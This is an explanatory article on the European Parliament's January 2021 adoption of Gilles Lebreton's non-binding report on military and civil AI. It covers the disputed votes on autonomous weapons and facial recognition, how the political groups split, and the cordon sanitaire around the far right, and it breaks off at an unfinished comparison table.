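# The European Parliament's vote on Gilles Lebreton's artificial intelligence report, January 2021

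## What was the Lebreton report, and how did it reach the full Parliament?

The Lebreton report, on artificial intelligence (AI) in military and civil uses, is named after Gilles Lebreton, who drafted it for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. On 20 January 2021 the full Parliament adopted it as a resolution, by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions. The resolution set out what Parliament wanted the EU and its member states to do about autonomous weapons, AI in courts and hospitals, and technologies such as facial recognition, but it had no legal force.

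Lebreton is a French law professor and a member of the Rassemblement National (RN), Marine Le Pen's party. He sat with the far-right Identity and Democracy (ID) group in the 2019 to 2024 Parliament. He was the report's rapporteur, the member who drafts a report for a committee and steers it to the vote. The day after the report was adopted, he issued a press release about "the RN report". An online summary of the resolution, *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, cites that press release as a source.

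His text was an own-initiative report, which Parliament wrote without a legislative proposal before it. For such a report, the committee drafts a motion for a resolution, and the full Parliament (the plenary) votes on it. If a majority approves the motion, it becomes Parliament's official position, and Parliament's president sends it to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and to the Commission, which proposes EU laws. Neither has to act on it. Two days after the vote, the Council's secretariat circulated *RESOLUTIONS and DECISIONS adopted by the European Parliament at its plenary part-session* (Council of the European Union, 2021), which lists the Lebreton resolution among 24 non-legislative acts of which the Council was "invited to take note". The Commission sent a response on 9 July 2021, according to the European Parliament's official procedure file, *Artificial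 intelligence*.

The resolution was non-binding, but it came when the Commission was about to propose an AI law. In the European Parliament's press release, *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, Lebreton presented the report as preparation for that proposal. Thomas Wahl, in *EP Input on AI*, described the resolution as input to the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI.

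Most members of the Parliament sit in political groups, which are alliances of national parties. In January 2021 there were seven. Each of the six groups other than Lebreton's group, ID, had a shadow rapporteur, a member who follows the report and negotiates on it for their group. Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, lists all six, but the official file leaves out Emmanuel Maurel.

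| Political group | Where it stood | Member on the file |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | Centre-right, largely Christian Democrats | Emil Radev |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | Centre-left | Marcos Ros Sempere |
| Renew Europe | Liberals and centrists | Karen Melchior |
| Identity and Democracy (ID) | Far right | Gilles Lebreton, rapporteur |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Greens, with regionalist parties | Sergey Lagodinsky |
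| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | Conservative right, wary of EU integration | Angel Dzhambazki |
| The Left (GUE/NGL until 18 December 2020) | Left of the social democrats | Emmanuel Maurel |

### What the text covers

The committee's version, the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), has 96 paragraphs, half of them under the heading of public international law and military uses. The committee noted in its preamble that the Commission's White Paper had left out military AI, which was a gap the report could fill.

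The committee first asked the Commission to adopt two definitions. An "AI system" is software, alone or inside a device, whose behaviour simulates intelligence by collecting and processing data, interpreting its surroundings and acting with some autonomy towards specific goals. Such a system is "autonomous" if it uses predetermined instructions without being limited to them, though its given goal and its developer's other design choices still constrain it.

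The committee's main demand was meaningful human control of both civil and military AI, which means that a person can understand, correct and stop a system and is responsible for what it does. Under the report, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for a system's effects even when those effects are accidental. The committee also set minimum requirements for military AI. It must be able to tell combatants from non-combatants and recognise a surrendering soldier, and it must not be trained on deliberately incomplete data.

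The report covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) at the greatest length. These weapons can select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. The committee called for an EU strategy against them and a ban on "killer robots", yet elsewhere in the report it accepted LAWS as a last resort under strict human control. Members later singled out that wording for separate votes. The committee also wanted the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty to cover LAWS, and a ban on giving them human form, so that nobody could mistake a robot for a person.

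On civil uses of AI, the committee worried about state authority. It wanted member states to rely less on foreign data and not to let powerful private companies with the best AI challenge or replace public authorities. In health care, doctors must always be free to depart from an AI system's solution. In the courts, AI may speed up proceedings, but a human must pass judgment, and people keep their right of appeal and their access to a human official. The transport paragraphs cover topics from railway signalling and self-driving cars to military logistics. A short part on private international law covers which country's courts and laws should apply in cross-border disputes.

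Three other demands drew wider public attention. The committee wanted an explicit ban on mass social scoring, in which public authorities rate citizens and restrict their rights accordingly. It wanted the makers of deepfakes (realistic forged video, audio or images) to label them as not original, and it wanted strict limits on their use in elections. On facial recognition, it asked the Commission only to assess the consequences of a moratorium and, depending on the findings, to consider one. The moratorium would cover use by public authorities in public spaces, schools and health care, and by police in places such as airports.

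### From working document to committee vote

Lebreton originally planned a narrower report. Parliament announced the referral to the Legal Affairs Committee on 16 January 2020, and he became rapporteur on 27 January. His working document of 29 April devoted considerable space to military AI. By his account in the European Parliament report, several members asked at a committee debate on 16 June that the report also cover state authority outside the military field, and he chose health and justice as the most sensitive cases. Some members also wanted it to cover private international law, which he added briefly, citing Parliament's limits on the length of such reports.

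The draft report followed on 14 July 2020 and the committee amendments on 15 September. Parltrack's count of 387 amendments covers the whole file, including amendments to other committees' draft opinions as well as to Lebreton's text.

Four committees sent Legal Affairs opinions with suggestions to incorporate, and these shaped the result a good deal. Urmas Paet, an Estonian member of Renew, wrote the opinion of the Foreign Affairs Committee, which had a stronger claim to be heard than the others because it was an "associated committee". Andreas Schwab (EPP) wrote for the Internal Market Committee, Ondřej Kovařík (Renew) for Transport and Patryk Jaki (ECR) for Civil Liberties.

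Legal Affairs incorporated much from the other committees' opinions into the final report. The passages on facial recognition, social scoring and deepfakes match the Civil Liberties opinion almost word for word. That committee had approved its opinion on 17 November by 56 votes to 4, and every Green and S&D member who voted supported it. A call for worldwide negotiations on AI arms control, now paragraph 20 of the report, had earlier appeared among the amendments to Paet's draft.

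One passage shows that the report was assembled from different texts. In paragraph 7 the committee asked AI researchers to build "this principle" into military systems, but the paragraph before it is about European security and contains no such principle. In Paet's draft, the request followed a sentence on the Martens clause, a long-standing rule of the law of war that appeals to humanity and the public conscience. Legal Affairs moved the clause to paragraph 15 but left the request in paragraph 7. Lebreton's name is on the report, but a lot of its wording came from members of other groups, and any judgement of his influence has to take that into account.

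The Legal Affairs Committee voted on 10 December 2020, with 16 in favour, 4 against and no abstentions. The sheet printed in the European Parliament report gives the names:

- In favour were seven EPP members, all three ID members, two from ECR, Melchior and Adrián Vázquez Lázara of Renew, Heidi Hautala of the Greens, and Sabrina Pignedoli, who belonged to no group.
- Against were Pascal Durand and Stéphane Séjourné of Renew, Lagodinsky of the Greens, and Maurel.

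Renew and the Greens therefore split. Five S&D members, including Ros Sempere, are on the attendance list but in none of the voting columns, and the sheet records no reason. Radev is not on the attendance list. Only two of the six shadow rapporteurs, Melchior and Dzhambazki, voted for the report. The four-to-one margin is a poor measure of support among the groups to the left of the EPP.

The Legal Affairs Committee voted on the report in December 2020 and tabled it for the plenary on 4 January 2021. The full Parliament adopted the resolution later that month. The online summary that cites Lebreton's press release wrongly states that the committee adopted the resolution on 20 January 2020, when the committee did not yet have a rapporteur.

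### Two days of voting and no debate

Rule 54 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure allowed amendments to an own-initiative report in plenary only from the rapporteur, to take account of new information, or from at least one tenth of the members, which meant 71 of 705. The same limit applied to requests for a separate vote (a vote on one paragraph alone) or a split vote (votes on parts of a paragraph one after another). A political group could table only an alternative motion, a complete rival text. Parltrack's *30 Amendments of Damian BOESELAGER related to 2024/2000(REG)*, a list of rule changes proposed in 2024, reproduces the rule's fourth paragraph.

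The limit on amendments already existed when the rule was numbered 48, as Parltrack records, and it remains in today's Rule 55, published by the European Parliament (2025). The older version mentions only amendments, so the evidence that split votes were also restricted in January 2021 is slightly weaker. The limit on amendments explains why Parliament's list of results attributes the single amendment on the Lebreton report to individual members and not to a group. Groups may still have been involved, since a large one could easily find 71 signatures among its own members.

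Groups used the alternative route that week. The European Parliament's *Announcement of voting results* (2021) shows that on 19 January Parliament rejected an ID counter-motion to a report on cultural heritage. It lists amendments to Lebreton's report but no counter-motion.

That day, 19 January, members held twelve roll-call votes on the details, which record each member's choice by name. Eleven were on seven paragraphs of the text and the twelfth was on the amendment, as listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Minutes of the sitting of 19 January 2021* (2022). Members voted on the whole text on 20 January. Because of the pandemic, they voted remotely, under a system that Parliament's Bureau had set up in March 2020. The ballot stayed open until 14.15, and the president read out the result later in the day, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes of the sitting of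 Wednesday 20 January 2021* (2021).

Nobody debated the report in plenary before the vote. After the committee stage, Digital Watch had expected a plenary discussion in January, as it wrote in *European Parliament committee adopts guidelines for military and non-military use of AI*, and Rule 54 provided for a "short presentation" of such motions. The contents list in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Minutes of the sitting of 18 January 2021* (2022) includes neither a debate nor a presentation on the report, and nor do the minutes of the next two days. A debate on 21 January would have come after the vote, and the procedure file records none between the tabling of the report and the result. Lebreton did speak in the chamber on 20 January, but in a debate on workers' right to disconnect.

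The agenda is only weak evidence that the lack of debate was a snub to a far-right rapporteur. Nine reports came to a final vote in the same session on 20 January, and the minutes show debates on seven of them. The other report without a debate, on how member states apply EU law, also came from the Legal Affairs Committee. Its rapporteur, Pignedoli, belonged to no political group, so the comparison doesn't rule out a snub, but a routine decision about Legal Affairs files would have produced the same agenda.

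Because there was no debate, members who wanted to put their reasons on record had to do so in writing. Parliament accepted explanations of vote of up to 400 words, as an exception, and published them on the members' pages.

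## Which wording was contested, and what happened to it?

The twelve votes of 19 January left the Legal Affairs Committee's text unchanged. Members rejected the amendment and kept every passage put to a vote. In the votes on passages, a vote against was a vote to delete. The totals come from the European Parliament's *Results of votes* (2021).

| Paragraph | What members voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
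|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, first part | Human supervision, transparency and explainability of AI systems | 668 | 2 | 23 |
| 22, second part | Independent audits of high-risk AI used by state authorities or the military | 386 | 253 | 54 |
| 28, first part | International talks and agreement on autonomous weapons | 396 | 257 | 39 |
| 28, second part | The EU's role in helping member states harmonise their approach to military AI | 571 | 71 | 51 |
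| 33 | The arms race in LAWS, which is moving faster than common rules | 396 | 274 | 23 |
| 34, first part | Human responsibility for life-and-death decisions, and a ban on systems wholly outside human control | 664 | 8 | 19 |
| 34, second part | LAWS only as a last resort and under strict human control | 360 | 314 | 19 |
| 37 | LAWS only in specified cases, under authorisation procedures set in advance | 362 | 301 | 30 |
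| 50 | A mechanism to enforce rules against the spread of LAWS | 417 | 215 | 61 |
| 56, first part | Considering a moratorium on facial recognition | 556 | 103 | 34 |
| 56, second part | Assessing the consequences of a moratorium first | 345 | 323 | 25 |
| 72, Amendment 1 | A change to the paragraph on mass surveillance and social scoring | 223 | 454 | 16 |

The vote on Amendment 1 is the hardest of these to interpret. The results list does not include the amendment's text or signatories. It would have changed paragraph 72, in which the committee asked for legal checks on mass surveillance, a ban on mass social scoring by public authorities, more responsibility for private AI developers under international law, and human supervision of AI in cross-border family cases such as child abduction. The 454 votes against the amendment therefore do not show what members thought of any one of these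 demands.

### Autonomous weapons

Seven of the twelve votes were on five paragraphs about autonomous weapons. Parliament had already called for international negotiations on a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in September 2018, by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. The Legal Affairs Committee recalled that position in paragraph 27 of Lebreton's report. It wanted an EU common position against LAWS that can attack without meaningful human control, and it insisted that human operators must always make the decision to select and attack a target. In paragraph 29 it called for a ban on "killer robots", a term it did not define.

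The disputed part of paragraph 34 begins "LAWS should be used only as a last resort" and adds that such weapons are lawful only under strict human control, with a person able to take over command at any time. Without it, the paragraph would still have held humans responsible for every life-and-death decision and demanded a ban, without exceptions, on systems entirely outside human control. Members approved that remainder by 664 votes to 8. Almost none of them opposed banning fully uncontrolled weapons, but they disagreed over whether Parliament should also say when a state may use LAWS.

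Kakko (2022), in *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*, objected to Parliament's last-resort wording because a condition for using a weapon is also a permission to use it. A state can use a weapon as a last resort only if it already has one, so Parliament was implicitly accepting that states would develop LAWS. And because a last resort is exceptional, each government would interpret for itself when it had reached that point. Kakko considered this a loophole for states with no interest in international rules, and gave an example of a questionable last resort in the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to launch nuclear weapons when nobody is left to press the button.

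The text supports the point about development well. In paragraph 32 the committee recalled Parliament's support for a ban on developing, producing and using LAWS, and made no exception for weapons under human control. Two paragraphs later it set out conditions for using them.

The loophole is smaller than Kakko suggested, though. Kakko treated a last resort as a situation in which human control might lapse, and quoted wording that matches Parliament's summary of the resolution, where the last resort and strict control appear in separate sentences. Paragraph 34 of the resolution joins them with "and" in one sentence, so a state would have to meet both conditions. A dead hand would fail the condition about control, and the end of the paragraph would ban that kind of system outright.

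A defender of the committee's text could also reply that the ban and the last-resort rule concern different weapons. Kakko set out the usual distinction between systems with a human "in the loop", which need a person to act; those with a human "on the loop", which perform most of the task while a person watches and can interrupt; and those with the human "out of the loop", which finish the task alone. On this reading, Parliament wanted to prohibit weapons with nobody in or on the loop and to restrict those that a person supervises.

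The European Parliament report offers some support for this. Paragraph 34 ends by singling out "human off the loop" systems for the ban. Paragraph 41 concerns the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research. It welcomes a funding exclusion that covers only lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of meaningful human control over strikes.

The reply conflicts with the committee's own definition. Paragraph 27 defines LAWS as weapons that lack meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. Under that definition, paragraph 34 would make weapons that lack meaningful control lawful as long as they are under strict control, and no weapon can meet both conditions. The sentence works only under a looser definition, in which no person has to decide on each attack.

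Even under the looser definition, the report contradicts itself, mostly on supervised weapons. One example is a weapon that picks its own targets while an officer watches a screen and can take over at any moment. It could be lawful as a last resort under paragraph 34, but it would be unacceptable under paragraph 27 because no human operator decided to attack that particular target. Kakko also doubted that such an officer has much control. People tend to trust machines, and an operator who only answers yes or no to a system's suggestions may have little basis for refusing.

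The report's conditions on use fit less well with its demand for a ban, probably because of how the report came together. In his explanatory statement, Lebreton described a plan to set principles for all military AI and then specific principles for LAWS, because they are especially dangerous. The conditions fit that plan, but the demand for a ban was carried over from 2018.

There was also a practical case for regulating the weapons instead of only condemning them. The European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution* (2018), put forward by members, warned that the EU could lose a technological edge if it imposed too many restrictions on itself and other powers ignored similar rules. It also stated that systems for defending against missiles and aircraft do not count as LAWS. If that is right, the last-resort sentence was not needed to keep missile defence legal.

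#### The other weapons paragraphs

Paragraph 37 raises the same problem as paragraph 34, and 301 members voted to delete it. The committee wanted states to use LAWS only in specific cases and under detailed authorisation procedures, written down in advance and open to the public or at least to the national parliament. This would make it harder for a government to deploy such weapons in secret, and would also create a legal procedure for using them.

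A text before the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022), part of a human rights organisation separate from the EU, reached a position similar to Parliament's on the basis of the right to life. According to the text, the European Convention on Human Rights requires a state to have a legal framework defining the limited circumstances in which it authorises the use of LAWS. As in Parliament, the crucial point was human control.

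Opposition to the other two paragraphs was weaker. In paragraph 33, which makes no demand, the committee observed that the major military powers keep their work on LAWS classified and have an interest in building the fastest and most effective offensive weapons regardless of the law. Paragraph 50 is about enforcing non-proliferation rules. Supporters of a complete ban might have disliked it, since such rules can leave a weapon with the states that already have it, but only 215 members voted to delete it.

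#### Who stood where

Members had disagreed about military AI since the previous summer, when the Foreign Affairs Committee amended Urmas Paet's draft opinion. Özlem Demirel, a German member of The Left, wanted the UN and the international community to ban all military use of AI, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Özlem DEMIREL related to 2020/2013(INI)*. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal in Renew, proposed a narrower ban. Under his amendment, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2020/2013(INI)*, no AI system, military or civilian, could ever decide automatically to end a human life. Another amendment on Parltrack invited Russia and the United States to halt all design, prototyping and production of LAWS.

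The final report is closest to Tudorache's position. In several paragraphs, the committee welcomed the use of military AI, for example in training, mine clearance and defence against drone swarms. But in paragraph 27 it ruled out letting AI replace human decisions on lethal attacks.

The clearest left-right division in plenary was over the first part of paragraph 28, on international talks. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2021) shows that 180 of the 182 EPP members who took part voted to keep the passage, as did all 97 from Renew and 62 of the 73 from ID. On the left, 136 of 144 S&D members, 70 of 73 Greens and all 37 from The Left voted against it. The ECR was divided, with 35 for, 7 against and 18 abstaining.

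It is unclear why the left wanted to delete a passage asking for an international agreement, but it may have objected to the forum. The committee wanted talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where, as Kakko explained, states decide by consensus and a few can hold up the rest. Some campaigners for a ban wanted to move the negotiations elsewhere. Yet paragraph 49 also called the CCW's expert group the relevant forum, and nobody requested a separate vote on that wording.

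The aim of the talks may have mattered more. Paragraph 28 describes them as an effort "to regulate emerging military technologies", while in paragraph 49 the committee asked for a legally binding instrument. This is a guess based on the wording, since the roll call doesn't record why members voted as they did.

Some of the opposition to the last-resort sentence must have come from outside the left. S&D, the Greens and The Left had 254 members voting or abstaining on paragraph 28. Even if all of them opposed the sentence, about 60 of the 314 votes against it came from the EPP, Renew, ID, the ECR or members without a group. The sentence would have been deleted if 24 of its supporters had voted against it.

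It is unclear how much this wording could have achieved. Santopinto argued in *The EU, Artificial Military Intelligence and Autonomous Lethal Weapons* that EU thinking on LAWS rests on concepts too ambiguous to have substantial consequences for development and industrial production, and paragraphs 27 and 34 fit that description rather well.

No binding international rules settled the question either. A year after the vote, Kakko described the CCW talks as stalled. Their most significant result by then was a set of 11 guiding principles from 2019, in which states agreed to ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command.

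### Who should set the rules for military AI?

In a press release quoted by the online summary *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Lebreton called the military, justice and health "areas of state sovereignty". In his explanatory statement, which he wrote as rapporteur and which members do not vote on, he accepted that the EU had good reason to consider legal limits on military AI, but added that it should respect the powers of the states and the UN.

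The committee gave the Union a larger role, which departs from the direction of Lebreton's explanatory statement. In paragraph 1 it asked for a common European legal framework with shared definitions and ethical principles, explicitly including military uses. In paragraph 15 it urged the Union to take the lead, with the UN, in promoting a worldwide framework. In paragraph 47 it said that cooperation on AI could create really powerful synergies only at the European level. These provisions would not have transferred command of any weapon to the Union, and paragraph 37 still leaves authorisation procedures to the state concerned.

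One amendment in the Foreign Affairs Committee called on member states to be "the deciding force" behind any agreement, drawing on existing practice in EU defence policy, NATO and national command structures. The final report contains no such statement.

The plenary voted on this question in the second part of paragraph 28, a modest sentence in which the committee gave the EU a potentially "crucial role" in bringing national policies on military AI closer together, with the aim of leading international discussions. Members kept it by 571 votes to 71. The groups on the left, which had just voted against the rest of the paragraph, mostly supported this sentence, as did nearly all of the EPP and every Renew member who voted. Demirel, who had wanted no military AI at all, also voted for it.

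Most of the 71 opponents were on the right, including 41 ID members, Lebreton among them, and 19 ECR members. Only four ID members supported the sentence, but most of the group's members from Italy's Lega abstained, and 31 ECR members voted in favour. The two votes on paragraph 28 divided Parliament differently. Left and right disagreed over how to describe the international talks, while opposition to the wording on the Union's role came mainly from part of the nationalist right.

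The 571 votes were for helping states to harmonise their approach to military AI, not for an EU law on it. States would still decide their own approach, so an MEP who was quite protective of national armies could accept this wording. Santopinto notes that the EU formally has no competence in military AI and can influence it only indirectly, for instance through its defence industrial policy.

Nearly everyone agreed with paragraph 22 that AI systems need human supervision and transparency. The disputed part called for independent audits and stress tests, and for an independent authority to supervise high-risk AI used by state bodies or the military. The committee did not specify whether this authority would be national or European, but 178 EPP members, 51 from the ECR and 23 from ID still voted to delete this part.

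Lebreton was again among them, so he voted to remove two passages from his own report, and both stayed in. Renew's votes decided the result on audits. The group had sided with the right on international talks, but on audits it joined S&D, the Greens and The Left. No member of these four groups voted against the audits, and only two abstained.

### Facial recognition

The closest of the twelve votes was on the wording in paragraph 56 that asked the Commission to assess the consequences of a facial recognition moratorium before considering one. Members kept the wording by 345 votes to 323.

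Deleting the disputed words would have made the demand stronger, because Parliament would have invited the Commission to consider a moratorium directly, with no study to complete first. The vote on those words was therefore not a near-defeat for the moratorium. The rest of the paragraph, which contained the moratorium itself, passed by 556 votes to 103. Some of the 323 members who voted against the assessment may have disliked the whole idea, but the 103 votes against the rest of the paragraph suggest that most of the 323 wanted firmer wording.

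The moratorium would have lasted until technical standards complied fully with fundamental rights, results were free of bias and discrimination, and there were strict safeguards against misuse. A member who thought existing systems failed these tests had little reason to wait for an assessment. A more cautious member could use the study to learn what disadvantages a moratorium would have, for example at airports, before asking for one.

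Here, too, some of the opposition must have come from outside the left. Even if all 254 members of S&D, the Greens and The Left who took part in the vote on paragraph 28 had voted against, about 70 of the 323 opposing votes would have come from other members. The passage came from the Civil Liberties opinion that Green and S&D members had backed, so the result is also a reason not to read too much into committee votes.

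Parliament publicised the cautious version. Its English summary of the adopted resolution mentions the invitation to assess the consequences of a moratorium but leaves out the invitation to consider imposing one.

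## Who voted for and against the report, and why?

The report passed on 20 January by a clear but modest majority. The shares below are calculated from the totals in the European Parliament's results list.

| Vote | Members | Share of the 690 votes recorded | Share of Parliament's 705 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 364 | 52.8% | 51.6% |
| Against | 274 | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Abstained | 52 | 7.5% | 7.4% |
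| No vote recorded | 15 | – | 2.1% |

The report needed only more votes for than against, so abstentions counted for neither side. Of the 638 members who voted for or against it, 57% were in favour, and it passed by 90 votes.

Two in five of the members who voted were against the report. Janes, a publisher of defence news and intelligence, gave the vote figures but wrote of the report's "overwhelming adoption", which the figures don't support. "Overwhelming" would have suited the previous day's near-unanimous votes on human supervision of AI and human responsibility for life-and-death decisions. Janes also called the text Parliament's "definitive position" on military AI, although Parliament could later change its position.

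Other coverage was more careful about the size of the majority. The Defense Post's *EU Adopts Ethical Guidelines for Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* reported simply that members had voted in favour, although its headline is misleading because only Parliament had adopted the guidelines.

### How the groups voted

The results list, Parliament's summary and Parltrack's file give only the vote totals, not how each political group or national delegation voted, so this section doesn't include a breakdown by group. The individual votes are public. Parliament published each member's final vote by name in the roll-call annex to the minutes of 20 January, and HowTheyVote, a website that presents Parliament's roll calls, has a page for the result.

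The final vote can't have been a straight split between S&D, the Greens and The Left on one side and the EPP, Renew and ID on the other. On 19 January, 254 members of the first three groups voted or abstained on the passage about international talks on autonomous weapons. Even if all of them had opposed the whole report the next day, about 20 of the 274 votes against would have come from elsewhere. The other three groups had 352 members in the 19 January vote, about a dozen fewer than the 364 who supported the report. These totals don't show how any one group voted.

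The group figures from 19 January are a poor way to fill the gap, because the alliances that day changed from one passage to the next. A member's view of one sentence is also a weak guide to their view of all 96 paragraphs.

The shadow rapporteurs' committee votes also don't establish how they voted in plenary. Only four of the six had voted in the Legal Affairs Committee six weeks before 20 January, two for and two against. The annex would show whether those four voted the same way again.

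Counts of how a group voted can also differ slightly depending on whether they include the corrections in the roll-call annex. Members can state after a vote that they meant to vote differently, or how they would have voted had they taken part. According to the European Parliament's minutes, these statements appear in the annex "for information only" and do not change the announced result, which was 364 votes to 274. Parliament kept the list of corrections open for two weeks after the session ended on 21 January, then closed it for translation and publication in the Official Journal.

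### Where members could give their reasons

There was no plenary debate on the report, so the natural place to look for members' reasons is the written explanations of vote on their own pages. Some members write many of these. Parltrack's *Activities of Geoffroy DIDIER* lists 1,470 by Didier, a French EPP member, and its *473 Written explanations of Roberta METSOLA* collects those of Metsola, a Maltese member of the same group.

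Members' written explanations of their votes can be quite brief. Metsola said she supported a change to the 2019 EU budget because it would reduce what each member state had to pay and encourage spending discipline. Such an explanation shows what one member chose to put on record, but it does not establish why a whole group voted as it did, and members who write nothing may have had other reasons.

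The European Parliament's voting list does not show which groups asked for separate and split votes on Lebreton's report. It attributes every such request to "MEPs". For the report on the European Arrest Warrant, which members voted on in the same session, the list names the groups that made requests, among them The Left, ID and the ECR. The requests on Lebreton's report show only which passages some members wanted to vote on separately.

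No stated reasons for the final vote are available here from any of the seven groups, so their motives remain unknown. The available evidence is Lebreton's public statements, amendments from the committee stage and the votes of 19 January. It shows what members might have liked or disliked about the text, but does not explain why they voted as they did.

### The case for the report

Lebreton argued publicly for adoption in a statement that Janes and The Defense Post quoted. He said AI poses many challenges that "need legal responses". He also said that in the armed forces, the courts and health care, AI should remain a tool that helps people decide or act, and should never relieve them of responsibility.

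This was a good description of what members agreed on, so it explains little about the vote. Hardly anyone opposed human supervision or human responsibility on 19 January, yet 274 members voted against the report the next day. Many of them must have accepted Lebreton's main point but found the text as a whole unacceptable.

Lebreton also made an argument about state authority that probably appealed to fewer people. The European Parliament's press release included part of it, in a warning that the use of AI in mass civil and military surveillance threatened "state sovereignty" as well as human rights. Nationalists could support the report to protect sovereignty, and civil libertarians could support it to protect human rights.

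Some members had a more practical reason to vote yes. Their committees had written parts of the text. Urmas Paet and Dragoş Tudorache, both of Renew, had worked on the Foreign Affairs opinion. This may have made the report easier for Renew to accept, but the group had split evenly in the Legal Affairs Committee.

### Objections to the text

Some critics thought the report too weak on weapons, according to B2, a news site on European defence. B2 asked in its headline whether the red line on killer robots had been crossed, and described Parliament's position as firm but "still considered too weak for some". Its introduction did not name the critics.

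The Left's objections of this kind are the best documented. Özlem Demirel had proposed a ban on all military AI in the Foreign Affairs Committee. She also wanted the opinion to recall that Parliament had already called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2014 and 2018, as Parltrack records. Anyone who started from those calls could easily see conditions for using LAWS as a step backwards.

Maurel's objection went beyond AI. Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2020/2013(INI)* records his amendment to a sentence in which the committee described European defence policy as guided by the principles of the UN Charter. He wanted it to say that the EU and its members "endeavour" to follow such principles, subject to their NATO obligations and to how the United States puts these into practice. The amendment reads as a protest against European dependence on Washington, which no change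 to the wording on LAWS would have addressed.

The Left published a study of military AI on 15 January, five days before the final vote. The study shows that the group was interested in the subject, but it was not a voting recommendation. The Defense Post mentioned critics who feared that arming Europe with autonomous systems would bring new forms of surveillance and propaganda and revive conflicts between major powers. It did not name them, and they were criticizing military AI in general, so their objections can't be taken as The Left's reasons for its vote on 20 January.

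Markéta Gregorová, of the Greens, had raised a narrower point about reliability. The Foreign Affairs draft included a request that states assess what their security could gain from AI weapons, for instance through fewer human errors. Her amendment, in Parltrack's *Activities of Markéta GREGOROVÁ related to 2020/2013(INI)*, added a reminder that a highly autonomous weapon could malfunction. The amendment doesn't show whether she or her group found the final report cautious enough.

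Although 314 members had voted to delete the last-resort sentence on weapons, only 274 voted against the whole report. At least 40 of those who wanted the sentence deleted therefore supported the report, abstained or did not vote. For those who then opposed the report, the sentence may have been the deciding reason or one of several objections.

Objections to the Union's role can explain fewer of the 274 votes against the report. Only 71 members had voted against the sentence on helping states to harmonise their approach to military AI. Even if all of them opposed the report, they would make up about a quarter of those votes. This estimate is imperfect because Parliament never voted separately on paragraph 1, which asked for a common European legal framework, and some members may have objected to that instead.

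The third complaint, too much regulation, had more support in the chamber, where 253 members, mostly from the EPP, had voted against independent audits of high-risk AI. One amendment to the Foreign Affairs opinion, reproduced by Parltrack, also warned that authoritarian states would not follow the EU's approach and would gain a military advantage from their own rules. A member who shared that concern might have voted against the report as too restrictive, unlike Demirel's allies, who opposed it for not going far enough. The same member might instead have supported it because the final text welcomed several military uses of AI and left LAWS available as a last resort.

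### Objections to the rapporteur

Some members may have voted against the report because a far-right politician had drafted it. That reason does not appear in any of the statements or amendments described above. It could hardly appear in the amendments, since their purpose was to change the report's wording. Members who objected to Lebreton might also have preferred to cite the text as their reason.

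The roll calls offer a partial test of whether members opposed the report because of its rapporteur. A member who voted to keep every disputed passage on 19 January and then voted against the whole report showed no objection to the most contested wording. If many members did this, it would be more plausible that they objected to Lebreton, though they might also have disliked one of the many paragraphs that never had a separate vote. The roll calls are less useful for members who tried to delete the last-resort sentence, because they already had a reason to oppose the text and their votes would look the same whether or not they also objected to Lebreton's party.

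## Did it matter that a far-right member led the file?

### How Lebreton got the report

Committees in the European Parliament share out reports by bargaining. Each political group has a coordinator and usually receives points in proportion to its size, which the coordinator uses to bid for the files the group wants. If the coordinators can't agree, the committee votes. A group as large as ID therefore had enough points to get some reports, unless the other groups refused to let it.

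The cordon sanitaire is an understanding among the other groups to exclude the far right, mainly from posts such as committee chair and vice-chair. It is not one of Parliament's rules, so those groups decide how far it goes. When the new committees first met on 10 July 2019, the Legal Affairs Committee rejected Lebreton himself as ID's nominee, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs apply cordon sanitaire against Identity and Democracy political group*. The Agriculture Committee rejected ID's nominee the same day.

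Six months later, Lebreton became rapporteur for the AI report in the committee that had rejected him. Parliament's procedure file gives the date of his appointment but doesn't show which other groups wanted the report or whether anyone objected. The simplest explanation is that the committee applied the cordon to its leadership but not to a non-binding report. The other groups treated the file as normal business, since all six appointed a shadow rapporteur.

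ID broke up after the 2024 election, and the Rassemblement National (RN) joined a new group, Patriots for Europe. The other groups extended the cordon to the Patriots and to the smaller Europe of Sovereign Nations group, as reported in Brussels Signal's *‘Cordon sanitaire’ for nationalists in European Parliament committees* (2024). The Patriots still obtained the rapporteur post on the EU's 2040 climate target. *The Creeping Integration of Far-right Parties in Europe*, published by the Berlin research institute SWP, treats this as a sign that the group wants to take part in policymaking. The post was more important than Lebreton's because the file led to negotiations on a binding target.

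On 5 May 2026, the Constitutional Affairs Committee voted by 14 to 11 to give the Patriots an own-initiative report on Parliament's oversight of the Commission. Seven EPP members voted in favour. *The cordon sanitaire at the European Parliament has been breached* (Magenta, 2026) presented this as a break with years of practice. It may well have been one for the EPP, but a far-right member had already led an own-initiative report six years earlier.

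Cooperation with the far right in plenary is more common than it was, but it is still the exception. Political scientist Nicolai von Ondarza told the German broadcaster DW that the mainstream pro-European majority still carries more than 80% of decisions, while majorities to the right are becoming more frequent. The European Policy Centre's *The European Parliament’s cordon sanitaire* describes the risk that Parliament will shut the far right out of committee work but adopt its ideas in plenary votes. Lebreton's report was closer to the reverse, because he took part in the committee work and other groups supplied much of his text.

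### How the result compares with other votes

Some of the 274 members who voted against the report may have objected to Lebreton's party, some to his text, and many to both. If the party mattered a lot, his report should have met more opposition than other rapporteurs' reports that week. The European Parliament results list shows that it did, by a wide margin.

| Rapporteur and group | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Share against |
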